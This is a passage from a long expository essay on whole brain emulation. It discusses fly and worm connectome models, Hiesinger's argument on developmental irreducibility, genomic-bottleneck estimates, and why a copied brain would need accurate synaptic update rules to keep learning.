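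The contrast with flies is only partial. Flies also learn, though the models by Shiu and by Lappalainen leave learning out. Some mammalian circuits, including those of the retina and parts of the brainstem, are fairly similar between individuals, so the methods that worked in flies may work there. Pooling data from many donors would probably do less harm there than in the cortex.

Early work on mouse cortex combines wiring maps with recordings of activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes MICrONS, a dataset of the positions, wiring and recorded activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers have used it to set the starting weights of artificial networks, which then did better on decision-making tasks than networks without the biological constraints. This shows that cortical wiring can be a good starting point for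 training, but it doesn't show that a copied cortex keeps what the mouse knew. Still, because the wiring and activity in MICrONS come from the same animal, the dataset provides the kind of evidence that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found could narrow down the possibilities.

### The models side by side

| Model | Copied from the animal | Assumed | Fitted or trained | Checked against living animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
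| BAAIWorm (2024) | Wiring and shapes of 136 worm neurons, with data on their electrical properties | The other 166 neurons can be left out | The network, using recorded activity | Zigzag movement towards an attractive source |
| Fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues (2024) | Wiring of 127,400 neurons in one fly | Identical neurons, no spontaneous firing, excitation or inhibition inferred from images | One number, the effect of a single synapse | 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, 91 per cent correct |
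| Embodied fly of Eon Systems (2026) | The same brain wiring, and a fly's body shape | Which output neurons matter and how strongly each affects movement | Body controllers, by imitating flies; the vision model, on a motion task | No new measurements; recognisable walking, grooming and feeding |
| Game demonstrations (2026) | Wiring from the male fly map | Varies by project | Often a flexible layer on top, or the connection strengths | Usually nothing beyond performance in the game |
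| Fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) | Wiring of 64 cell types, from partial maps | The same circuit behind every unit of the eye, shared parameters within each type | 734 parameters, on a motion task | Responses of individual cell types in 26 studies |

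## Whether development can be skipped

The worm and fly models all started from adult wiring, and none simulated how the animals had acquired it. According to premise 1 of the shortcut claim, this omission does no harm, because an adult's abilities depend on the brain's present condition and not on its history as such.

Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin who studies how genes wire the brains of flies, gives growth a much larger role in *The Self-Assembling Brain*. He argues that the information in any neural network, biological or artificial, must unfold through a process that takes time and energy and has no shortcuts. If he is right, there may be no way to have an adult brain's abilities without going through the growth that produced them.

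### Why a genome is not a blueprint

No stretch of human DNA stands for a particular synapse the way a line on a blueprint stands for a particular wall. Most genes are instructions for making proteins, and some of those proteins attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off. Growth is therefore a loop: a cell's active genes determine its proteins, and those proteins, together with signals from other cells, determine which genes become active next. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, Hiesinger writes that a given step may not have been possible earlier and may never be possible again.

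Hiesinger gives an example in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), a podcast interview. Suppose a mutation makes a common metabolic enzyme 5 per cent more active. The heart and kidneys may work exactly as before, but one kind of neuron might have less time to form synapses, and so make fewer connections of one type and more of another. Someone looking for "the gene for" those connections would never suspect the enzyme. Hiesinger thinks evolution can program a system like this only by trying mutations and keeping the ones that turn out well.

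In the womb, young neurons begin to fire spontaneously, and waves of activity alter the brain's connections before the senses supply any input. Later, development depends on sensory input at particular times, and a child deprived of it may never fully gain the ability it supports. Growth and learning therefore overlap in a brain, whereas engineers usually fix an artificial network's structure before training it.

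### Rule 110

To show how a short set of instructions can have an intricate result, Hiesinger uses a system called Rule 110. It starts with a row of squares, each black or white, and a rule for filling in the row below. A square is black if the square directly above it or the one above and to its right is black, unless all three of the nearest squares above it are black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black square produces these rows:

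```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

Anyone can continue the Rule 110 pattern on squared paper, but it stays irregular for many hundreds of rows. A colleague of the physicist Stephen Wolfram proved that, with a suitable first row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running its steps. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after a century of 5 per cent annual growth, 1.05¹⁰⁰ or about 131 times the original sum, without anyone working out each year in turn. Hiesinger says no formula gives row 1,000 of Rule 110, and he suspects that none gives what a genome will produce either. Biologists know that an apple seed produces an apple tree because they have seen it happen. If they had only the seed's DNA, he thinks they would have to let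 it grow to find out.

The proof doesn't quite establish this even for Rule 110. It implies that no procedure can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do, such as whether a certain shape will ever appear. There could still be a faster way to calculate one particular row, although nobody seems to have found one. An irreducible process can also be quick. Reaching row 1,000 from a single square means filling in about 500,000 squares, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

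Hiesinger calls Rule 110 "not a good model" of brain development and uses it only to show that tiny rules can have complicated results. Unlike Rule 110, brain development can reach much the same result by different routes, which weakens the case for irreducibility. He mentions that researchers can kill half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system and the result is still orderly, because the surviving cells fill the space. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar process in vertebrates. Fibres from the eye reach their target in more or less random order, then rearrange themselves into a smooth map of the retina as activity alters connections and the new connections alter activity. Someone who knows that this loop settles into a smooth map can predict the map without following individual fibres. The large-scale layout of a brain may therefore be predictable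 even if the exact position of each synapse is not.

### Under a gigabyte of DNA, most of a petabyte of wiring

A rough calculation shows how much a genome leaves out. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, each holding one of four bases. Each base takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

Now suppose someone numbers all 86 billion neurons in the brain and writes down the target of every synapse. One number takes

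log₂(86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 bits

If there are 170 trillion synapses, a full list of them takes about 6.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 0.8 petabytes. That is a million times the size of the genome, and it doesn't include each synapse's strength.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made a similar estimate with rounder numbers and called the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". He concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. The worm *C. elegans* could be an exception. Recording which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes 302² bits, or about 91,000, and its genome could hold about two thousand times that much.

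The factor of a million overstates the difference because it compares a compact set of instructions with a wasteful list. The list allows any neuron to contact any other, but most real connections are local. If each neuron's targets were all among its nearest 10,000 neighbours, specifying each target would take 13 bits instead of 36. The list would still take up about 0.3 petabytes, so locality alone doesn't help much. Regularity can help far more. If each neuron connected only to its four nearest neighbours, one sentence would be enough to describe the wiring of all 86 billion. *Constructive connectomics* makes the same criticism of an estimate for the mouse, whose wiring would take roughly 10 terabytes to list. It proposes that related cells share patterns of gene activity and that growing fibres can use these patterns to find their way, so that the family tree of the cells serves as a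 compressed wiring code.

A better measure of the information in a brain's wiring is the length of the shortest program that would print the wiring exactly, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Running a program adds almost nothing by this measure. Row 1,000 of Rule 110 looks complicated, but "start with one black square and apply Rule 110 until row 1,000" describes it completely. Hiesinger told TechTalks that a gigabyte of genome can produce much more information through growth. That is true if information means the length of a connection-by-connection list, but the shortest description can become much longer only if something besides the genome contributes.

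DNA is not the only thing that shapes a living animal's brain. The egg also supplies proteins and structures, and chance plays a part. *The Genetics of Brain Wiring* explains that small numbers of molecules guide a growing fibre, so random fluctuations in those numbers can affect where it goes, although the system as a whole absorbs much of this noise. Experience then changes the connections for the rest of the animal's life. Even identical twins, who begin with nearly the same DNA, end up with different synapses.

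Nobody knows how much of the 0.8 petabytes is regular pattern and how much comes from accident or experience. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, because the genome holds far less information than the synapses. This inference holds only for wiring that no short rule describes, since a short rule could produce the same grid, of any size, in every brain. But anyone copying a particular person has to capture that irregular wiring, because it isn't in the genome.

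### Kurzweil, Myers and a million lines of code

In August 2010, Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued over how much a genome reveals about the brain. Myers's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* quotes a report of Kurzweil's calculation. Kurzweil says the genome's 800 million bytes compress to 50 million once redundancy is removed. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, which might be enough to simulate a human brain.

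Myers calls the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He says the genome supplies molecular tools that cells use as they respond to one another and their surroundings, so Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from the genome. His example is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Biologists learned what RHEB does by altering some proteins and measuring the effect on others, and nobody could have calculated its function from its sequence.

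Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome's size to argue that the brain's design is simpler than many people think, and that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He also pointed to repetition in the brain, such as a module of four types of neuron that recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the amount of information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of that process. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in a chip and conclude that all its software must be simple.

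Kurzweil is right that the genome limits how much information a brain can inherit through its DNA. That limit is 800 million bytes, and his lower figure of 25 million is much less certain. He assumes that only half the genome is involved in building the brain, but according to Hiesinger, nearly all human genes play a part in brain development. A short genome is also enough to build a brain only because cells and chemistry carry out its instructions, and a programmer would have to write code for the cells and chemistry too.

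The comparison with a chip doesn't refute Kurzweil's limit, because programmers outside the chip wrote the software. It shows that a brain can acquire information from outside, as a child does from her parents and teachers, but not that growth itself creates information. Myers's argument about usefulness is stronger. A short description can be very hard to find, and someone who has it may still have to run it to learn what it produces. Rule 110 can be stated in one sentence, but establishing what it can do took a mathematical proof.

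*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. They disagree about how complex the brain is, but neither answer would rule out emulation, which starts from a finished brain. Myers points out that the cortex contains vast numbers of pyramidal neurons, which share a recognisable shape but differ individually in ways the genome doesn't specify. He says that if someone built Kurzweil's cortex from identical modules, the result could not be an emulation of Kurzweil, which is a good argument for scanning Kurzweil's own brain to emulate him.

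### Copying row 1,000

Someone who has row 1,000 of a Rule 110 pattern can continue it even if all the earlier rows are lost, because row 1,001 depends only on row 1,000 and the rule. If Rule 110 is irreducible, nobody can calculate row 1,000 from row 1 without doing the work in between, but once somebody has done that work, anyone can copy the result.

If development is irreducible, nobody can get from a genome to an adult brain without running the development, but that doesn't prevent copying a brain that has already developed. An emulation of an adult would still depend on that adult's childhood, but the copy would not have to live through it again. Developers already do something similar when they copy a trained network's weights instead of repeating its training. The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues never went through development either, and it still predicted which taste neurons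 would make a fly extend its proboscis. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the same untrained approach to a map that includes the nerve cord.

Hiesinger's argument therefore doesn't refute premise 1, but skipping development requires much more measurement. The instructions for producing row 1,000 fit in a sentence, while a copier has to record up to 1,000 squares. For a brain, instead of using a genome of less than a gigabyte, the copier has to record a large part of a petabyte of wiring, as well as parameters that the wiring doesn't show. One wrong square can also affect a region that widens by up to two squares with every row. The copier still needs the rule, too. Rule 110 is easy to work out because two successive long rows will usually show what happens in all eight possible cases, but working out the rules for neurons takes years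 of experiments. Premises 2 and 3 already covered all these difficulties, and Hiesinger's argument doesn't change that.

He also has a separate objection to emulation, which he gives in the Brain Inspired interview: a copy of human intelligence would need every molecule, because removing any component from a biological system has surprising consequences. This objection concerns how much detail a copy needs, and it would apply even if development were completely predictable. Evidence from growing brains gives it only limited support. A protein that guided a fibre to its target before birth may have no further role, in which case an adult copy needs the connection but not the protein. *The Genetics of Brain Wiring* also reports that removing any one of many components may have little effect, although it can leave the system more sensitive to other changes.

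Hiesinger's point is stronger where adult brains reuse the processes that grew them. To form a long-term memory, for instance, neurons switch on genes and make new proteins, so an emulation that keeps learning must at least reproduce the effects of that process. Hiesinger accepts that a simplified copy might be impressive, and even more intelligent than a human in many ways, but he argues that it would not have human intelligence.

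### Growing a brain without a scan

Irreducibility applies directly to growing a brain inside a computer. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, an online post whose author calls it very speculative and disclaims expertise, suggests simulating the nervous system from the start of its development, which would remove the need for a scan. Researchers would first simulate the chemistry of proteins and train a faster model to imitate the results. They would use the protein models to simulate the structures inside cells, use those to model whole cells, and then let the simulated cells grow into a brain. At each level they would check the model against experiments, starting with roundworms.

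The post's main argument is that an emulation must be able to learn, so its builders have to simulate how neurons form and remove connections anyway. Starting the simulation from the embryo might then not be much harder. The post also points out that identical parts can share parameters, as they do in the fly vision model.

The second point is correct but limited, and the first underestimates development. *The Genetics of Brain Wiring* lists what an embryo has to do, including turning cells into the right types, moving them into place and steering fibres towards distant targets. Adult learning involves little of this, so a model that handles changes in an adult's synapses could include nothing about how the cortex forms. Laasch, who models the cortex by combining a simulation of growing tissue with local wiring rules, says the rules that drive the cortex's formation "remain poorly understood".

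Even a successful scanless emulation would repeat development inside the computer, so it would not be a shortcut in the sense of premise 1. A simulated newborn would still need something like a childhood. A fast computer might get through those years quickly, but somebody would have to supply a world for the child to learn from. The result would also be a different person from the adult whose genome the programmers used, because the genome does not record the chance events and experiences that shaped that adult.

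Existing simulations of growth are far smaller. In *Structure as Computation*, Zhou (2026) starts with one simulated stem cell and applies rules derived from gene activity in mouse cells. This produces 5,000 cells, only 85 of them mature neurons, and 200,400 synapses. Before training, the network recognises handwritten digits no better than chance. After one pass through the training images, it gets about 90 per cent right. Zhou takes this as a sign that growth produces wiring especially suited to rapid learning. However, even a simple classifier with no hidden neurons can reach about 90 per cent on this test, so the score is weak evidence for the value of growth without a comparison with a randomly wired network of the same size. The experiment shows more clearly that the grown network needed training to recognise digits.

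### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

Many animals are born with impressive abilities. Spiders build webs without being taught, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Zador concludes that much of what animals can do comes from wiring rules that evolution has stored in the genome, and that learning builds on them.

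Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small code can hold such abilities. They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them:

w_ij = g(label_i, label_j)

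Applying g to every pair fills in the whole large network. The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the small network's 1,973. It got 94 per cent of the digits right as soon as the small network had filled it in, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary network after full training. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance fell to chance, so the network's ability depended on which connections had which strengths.

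| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94 per cent, against 98 for a fully trained network |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79 per cent |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76 per cent, against 89 for a fully trained network |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500 times | Nearly as good as a trained network |
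| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | Close to its eventual level |

Compression sometimes improved the solution. With ordinary training, the simulated cheetah often learned to tumble or slide along on its back, but it ran normally when controlled by compressed networks. These networks also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger. On the photographs, compressed networks started with higher scores but then improved no faster than others at the same level. A network compressed for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than an untrained one.

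These results support Zador's claim that a compact code can give a network abilities before it has any experience. They do not show how to produce that code without first acquiring the abilities. To find the code for digits, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network on 10,000 images, adjusted the small network to match it, used the small network to generate new weights for the large one, and repeated this cycle 500 times. This took about 83 passes through the training images, roughly four times as many as an ordinary network needed. In nature, evolution did the corresponding work over hundreds of millions of years.

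The method also shows that a code can be compact without being irreducible, because the function g gives the strength of any connection directly, without calculating the others or simulating growth. Shuvaev and colleagues say they did not intend the method as a realistic model of development. But it means that the small size of the human genome is not, by itself, evidence that every step of growth is necessary.

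Other researchers rely more on evolution or growth to build networks. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved the probabilities of connection between different types of spiking neuron and obtained networks with some innate ability to compute and control movement. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that recurrent networks generated from a compact code coped better than directly trained ones as tasks became harder and modules larger. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from an artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. That comparison included only 65 competent random networks, whose weights also followed a different distribution. It did not test another kind of compact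 code, so the advantage may come from having a compact code rather than from growth.

### Working back from wiring to the rules of growth

Researchers can look for growth rules that would produce wiring they have already mapped, rather than inventing the rules. CONGA, short for Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm, is a 2026 framework that does this for the mouse. It uses neural cellular automata, which resemble Rule 110 but replace the fixed rule with a small trained network. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) describes how Alexander Mordvintsev of Google used the technique to grow pictures of butterflies on a screen. When one butterfly lost a wing in a collision, the same local rules regrew the wing.

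Training adjusts CONGA's local rule until the pattern it grows resembles data from tracing fibres through mouse brains. The researchers then compare the model's internal values with gene activity at the same places in the brain. CONGA did better than a simple linear model without growth, but only when CONGA's size was restricted. This is consistent with the idea that brain wiring follows compact rules, but doing better than a simple model is not strong evidence that CONGA has found the rules that mouse brains follow.

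Researchers have tried something similar with the worm. They gave an algorithm the worm's adult wiring and let it search for a path to it. Institut du Cerveau, a brain research institute in Paris, reports that a few simple rules in the simulation reproduced, on average, the stages through which the wiring develops. In *Building a small brain with a simple stochastic generative model*, Richter and Schneidman (2024) also study the growing worm's wiring with simple rules, which include chance.

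Both CONGA and the Paris simulation need a map of the finished wiring before they can search for a way to grow it, so neither removes the need for a scan. They may still be useful once a scan has been made. If researchers knew the rules behind the regular part of a brain's wiring, software could use them to flag a fibre that it had probably traced wrongly, or to fill in a damaged region with typical connections. It could not restore the connections in that region that came from chance or from the person's own experience.

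## Why a copied brain must go on learning

A copy of an adult brain can leave out most of the rules that grew the brain, but it needs the rules by which the brain keeps changing. Most artificial networks now in use run with fixed weights. A language model can refer back to what a user typed earlier because that text is still part of its input, but the text is not stored in the weights. In a brain, training and use happen at the same time and in the same synapses, so a conversation changes some of the synapses involved in it.

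The equation given earlier for a brain's state, dx/dt = f(x; W, p, u), treats the wiring W and the parameters p as fixed while the state x responds to the input u. In a living brain the parameters follow a law of their own:

dp/dt = h(p; x, W, m)

Here m stands for chemical signals such as hormones and neuromodulators. The wiring changes too, in steps, as synapses appear and disappear. Premise 3 of the shortcut claim requires scientists to know these update rules as well as f. The update rules are the harder part because they cover several processes that run at very different speeds.

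### Milliseconds to seconds

Signalling, which belongs to f, takes milliseconds. Ions flow through channels in a neuron's membrane, and modellers still describe this flow with the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. A scan reveals little about the channels, so modellers rely on recordings of living cells.

Over the next few seconds, a synapse that fires repeatedly can run short of neurotransmitter. The Tsodyks-Markram model, one of two common models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, treats the neurotransmitter as a store that each spike partly drains:

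response = U · R

R is the fraction of the store that is available, and U is the share of that available part that a spike uses. After the spike, R drops to (1 − U)R and then climbs back towards 1. Suppose U is 0.5, the store recovers with a time constant of 800 ms, and spikes arrive every 100 ms. The second response is then 56 per cent as strong as the first, and the third 36 per cent. The synapse recovers after a few seconds of rest. Other synapses briefly grow stronger with use.

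Both models are simple, but they fit recordings well. An electron microscope can show the packets that hold the neurotransmitter, but a single image can't show how fast the store refills. Researchers measure that rate by recording from connected pairs of living neurons.

### Minutes to hours

The changes that neuroscientists associate with memory last longer. At many excitatory synapses, the neurotransmitter acts on proteins called AMPA receptors, and a synapse with more of them on its surface has a stronger effect. When both neurons are intensely active together, calcium enters the receiving neuron, which responds by adding receptors. Weaker, prolonged activity can remove them. Biologists call the strengthening long-term potentiation and the weakening long-term depression. When Getz, Ducros and colleagues stopped the receptors from moving, long-term potentiation did not appear (*High-resolution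 imaging and manipulation of endogenous AMPA receptor surface mobility*, 2022).

A popular model of these changes depends only on the timing of spikes. In the version that *Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on designing brain-like chips, uses, each spike leaves a trace that starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 20 ms:

- when the receiving neuron spikes, w rises by A₊ · x_pre
- when the sending neuron spikes, w falls by A₋ · x_post

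Here w is the strength of the synapse, and x_pre and x_post are the traces of the sending and receiving neurons. Both A₊ and A₋ are 0.01, and w starts at 0.5. If the sending neuron fires 10 ms before the receiving one, w rises by 0.01 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.006. Fifty such pairs, well separated in time, raise w to 0.80. Fifty pairs in the opposite order lower it from 0.5 to 0.20.

Real synapses are less uniform. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple timing rules miss the effects of firing rate and bursts. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a different rule in the hippocampus, which people need to remember events. There, a single long calcium signal in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive input, can strengthen synapses that were active within seconds before or after it. The timing rule cannot produce this, because after one second a trace has shrunk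 by a factor of e⁵⁰. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a proposed rule for the cerebellum that contradicts the accepted one and lacks support from eye-movement data.

The rules for learning can even differ within one cell. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound. Responses to sound then grew in the neurons' outermost dendrites but not in the dendrites near the cell body. A model that treats each neuron as a single point cannot represent that difference.

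Much of the evidence also comes from brain slices in a dish, which experimenters stimulate repeatedly with precise timing. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, whether lasting changes occur in the same way amid the irregular activity of a living animal is one of the great unsolved questions, though the paper reports that plasticity withstood that kind of variability.

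A scan records the structure that learning had produced by the time of death. Synapse size reliably predicts strength in one area of mouse cortex, so a scan may capture much of learning's effect on synapses there, if fixation preserves their size. But size doesn't show how a synapse would respond to the next pair of spikes. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* adds that learning can change a dendrite's ion channels and how easily the dendrite responds. A scan would largely miss these changes.

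### Days to weeks

Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites that microscopes can follow in a living animal. Spines come and go throughout adult life. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what drives this. Stimulation that strengthens synapses can also produce the beginnings of new spines within minutes, which more closely connects neurons that fire together. Over longer periods the effect often reverses. Blocking activity for more than eight hours can make neurons grow spines, and raising it can make them lose spines. This slower response pulls activity back towards its usual level. Without it, growth driven by joint activity could keep accelerating, since more connections bring more joint activity. However, some experiments found that blocking activity for a long time removes spines, so the direction of the change is hard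 to predict.

Large spines and old ones tend to survive. Non-neuronal cells and the material between cells also affect the odds. Even knowing all these factors, researchers can't predict exactly where or when a synapse will form or vanish, and some turnover continues even when experimenters block all activity. Modellers therefore treat turnover as a random process with adjustable probabilities. An emulation could do the same, because it has to match those probabilities but doesn't have to reproduce each individual change.

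In a brain scan, spine sizes indicate which synapses are likely to last, and the paths of the fibres show where two neurons come close enough to form a new one. The scan can't show how fast synapses turn over. Most of the evidence concerns excitatory synapses, but inhibitory ones change too. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* followed inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks and found that fear training reorganised those on the dendrites and stabilised those near the start of the output fibre, where spikes begin.

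### What a frozen emulation could do

A frozen emulation, meaning one without long-term plasticity, could understand a question, recall the scanned person's childhood and reply if its signalling rules and parameters were right. It could hold a telephone number in mind while the relevant neurons kept firing. Once that activity died away, it would have no trace of the number or the conversation. Zanichelli and colleagues use two frozen designs to estimate the computing needs of a human emulation, and they say that such emulations could not form new memories.

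The case of Henry Molaison, an American epilepsy patient, gives some idea of what an emulation that cannot learn might be like. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could converse and remember much of his earlier life, but he forgot new events within minutes. He still became better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Such an emulation would not improve even at this task.

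One sceptic of emulation argued in 2026 that a frozen copy would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. Molaison lived for 55 years after an operation that left him largely unable to remember new events, so coherent behaviour evidently doesn't depend on that ability. It may depend on other adjustments that his brain continued to make. Living neurons need some of these adjustments because their proteins and synapses keep changing. A frozen model's parameters don't change, so if they were correct at the start, there is no obvious reason for the copy to break down after a few minutes. But any real scan would leave them slightly wrong, and the copy could not correct itself the way a goldfish retunes its memory of eye position.

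### A recognisable person who drifts

The same sceptic thinks that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be coherent and would at first resemble the original. Its learning, emotions and personality would then diverge, much as a person's might after long-term drug use. It might also reach states that no biological brain can enter.

The timing rule shows how this could happen. Suppose two neurons each fire about once a second, independently of each other. A trace then averages 0.02, so strengthening and weakening each change w by about 0.0002 a second and cancel. If the emulation's A₊ is 5 per cent too high, at 0.0105, w instead gains an average of 0.00001 a second. After a minute the error is 0.0006, too small to notice. After 14 hours it is 0.5, enough to double the average strength of synapses of this kind. Under the correct rule, individual synapses would still wander at random,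 but the average over thousands of them would stay roughly constant. A real brain has slower processes that oppose such a change, and an emulation would need those too.

The sceptic cites evidence that small chemical differences affect learning. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing. A variant of the COMT gene that changes one amino acid in an enzyme affects thinking, and sleep loss interferes with storing memories. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which the sceptic takes as a sign that signalling is more robust than the update rules.

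Experiments on mice support the claim about genes. In *Impaired AMPARs Translocation into Dendritic Spines with Motor Skill Learning* (2023), Suresh and Dunaevsky trained mice to reach with one forelimb. Some lacked a single gene, *Fmr1*, as a model of human fragile X syndrome. These mice learned less well. They grew new spines as normal mice do, but AMPA receptors did not gradually accumulate in their stable spines. An earlier study found that such mice form fewer new spines, so the effect on spine growth remains unsettled. If Suresh and Dunaevsky are right, an emulation could reproduce spine growth correctly and still learn badly.

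The claim about sleep also has some support. *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* describes repeated imaging of the motor cortex in 12 mice over two days. Learning tends to add GluA1-containing AMPA receptors, but the mice showed a net loss of them after sleeping. An emulation may therefore need to sleep or run an equivalent process, though the experiment doesn't establish that losing sleep harms memory through this mechanism.

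The drugs are weaker evidence for the sceptic's contrast between signalling and learning. Benzodiazepines impair memory by strengthening the effect of an inhibitory neurotransmitter, which is a direct change to signalling. SSRIs and the COMT variant alter the levels of neuromodulators, which affect both signalling and learning. The comparison with brain damage is also uneven, because an injury removes tissue in particular places, whereas a drug acts on synapses in many regions at once. A signalling error in the same direction across the whole brain might be just as harmful. The prediction of drift survives this criticism, but it does not follow that builders can be less careful about signalling.

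### Three ways to measure the rules, and a fourth

To find the update rules, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known condition, changes after a known input. Of the three sources the sceptic considers, scans of activity in whole brain regions are the least promising, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would give the same average.

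Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each sample shows only one moment because preserving the neurons kills them. A million samples might be enough if every cell type follows its own simple rule. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers could need more than 100 million. Even then, neurons in a dish lack the surroundings of a living brain.

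The third possibility is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rule from them. A simulation shows every step as well as the outcome, but it is slow. Simulating ten seconds of activity for about 1,000 molecules in a single spine took roughly 2,400 hours on one processor core. At that rate, simulating an hour of activity would take about 864,000 hours, and the simulation covered only one chain of reactions.

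Researchers can watch synapses in an intact brain, contrary to the sceptic's claim that any method sharp enough to resolve them destroys the tissue. For *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors*, Graves, Roth and colleagues (2021) bred mice whose AMPA receptors carry a fluorescent label and imaged hundreds of thousands of synapses while the animals behaved. *Cross-modality supervised image restoration enables nanoscale tracking of synaptic plasticity* explains that the label's brightness gives an estimate of the synapse's strength, though the limited resolution of microscopes in living tissue makes the measurement difficult.

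These images alone still don't supply an update rule. Imaging that labels only synapses doesn't identify the neurons on either side, and a rule has to relate the change in a synapse to the activity of both. A full wiring map does identify them, but it captures a single moment. Researchers could image an animal's synapses for weeks while recording activity, then slice and image the same brain to map its wiring, and match the two sets of images. Fauth and colleagues call for similar work that combines repeated mapping of connections with detailed measurements of proteins.

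If people share most of their update rules and differ mainly in wiring, scientists might need to do most of this work only once. Genetic variants such as the one in COMT would require adjustments for each person, but a builder could sequence those genes from the donor's tissue.

### Hormones, senses and a world

Some critics object that a brain without a body is a different system. Myers compared an emulation without a modelled world to a brain in a sensory deprivation tank, and doubted that anyone could understand a brain in isolation from its physiology, hormones and senses. Some philosophers go further and regard the body as part of the mind. Defenders of emulation usually reply that builders can model a body and surroundings in less detail than the brain, just as a chemist can predict the speed of a reaction in water without following every water molecule.

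*Everything and More*, an article in The Journal of Philosophy, calls this kind of objection "not a deep obstacle". Supplying inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with should be far easier than copying a brain, so anyone who had managed the copy could probably manage the rest. This seems right about the amount of work, but mistakes in the surroundings are more serious when the copied brain goes on learning.

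Tan, Roth and colleagues removed both eyes from mice and tracked synapses in the visual cortex (*Lamina-specific AMPA receptor dynamics following visual deprivation in vivo*, 2020). Some synapses became stronger, and the effect was greater in deep synapses than in shallow ones. According to Fauth and colleagues, neurons that lose their input also tend to grow extra spines. An emulation with correct update rules but poor sensory input would therefore rewire itself, as a deprived brain does. If the emulation's synapses could not change, poor input could make it perform badly but could not damage what it knew.

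Learning can also help an emulation adapt to a body that differs from the original. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for copying the original body closely, which is that people's movements are tuned to the weight and length of their own limbs, and hormones continually affect mood and drives. But people can lose limbs or receive artificial ears without becoming someone else, which suggests that an approximate body would be enough if the emulation can adapt to it. A frozen emulation can't, so it would need an accurate body from the start. The fly in Eon's simulation avoided this problem only because its builders set the link between brain and body by hand.

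Hormones are probably easier to approximate than senses. Blood carries them throughout the brain, so a single concentration that varies over the day might be enough to represent each hormone. The builders would still have to know how each type of neuron responds, which is again a problem of finding the update rules.

### A test that lasts long enough

Existing tests are too short to detect most errors in learning. In ZAPBench, a benchmark that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds in more than 70,000 neurons. A model that no longer learns could do well on this test. Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal must behave indistinguishably from a real one, including when it learns. This test remains mostly an idea. Training an animal before scanning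 it, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, would test whether the emulation remembers its training but not whether it can learn something new.

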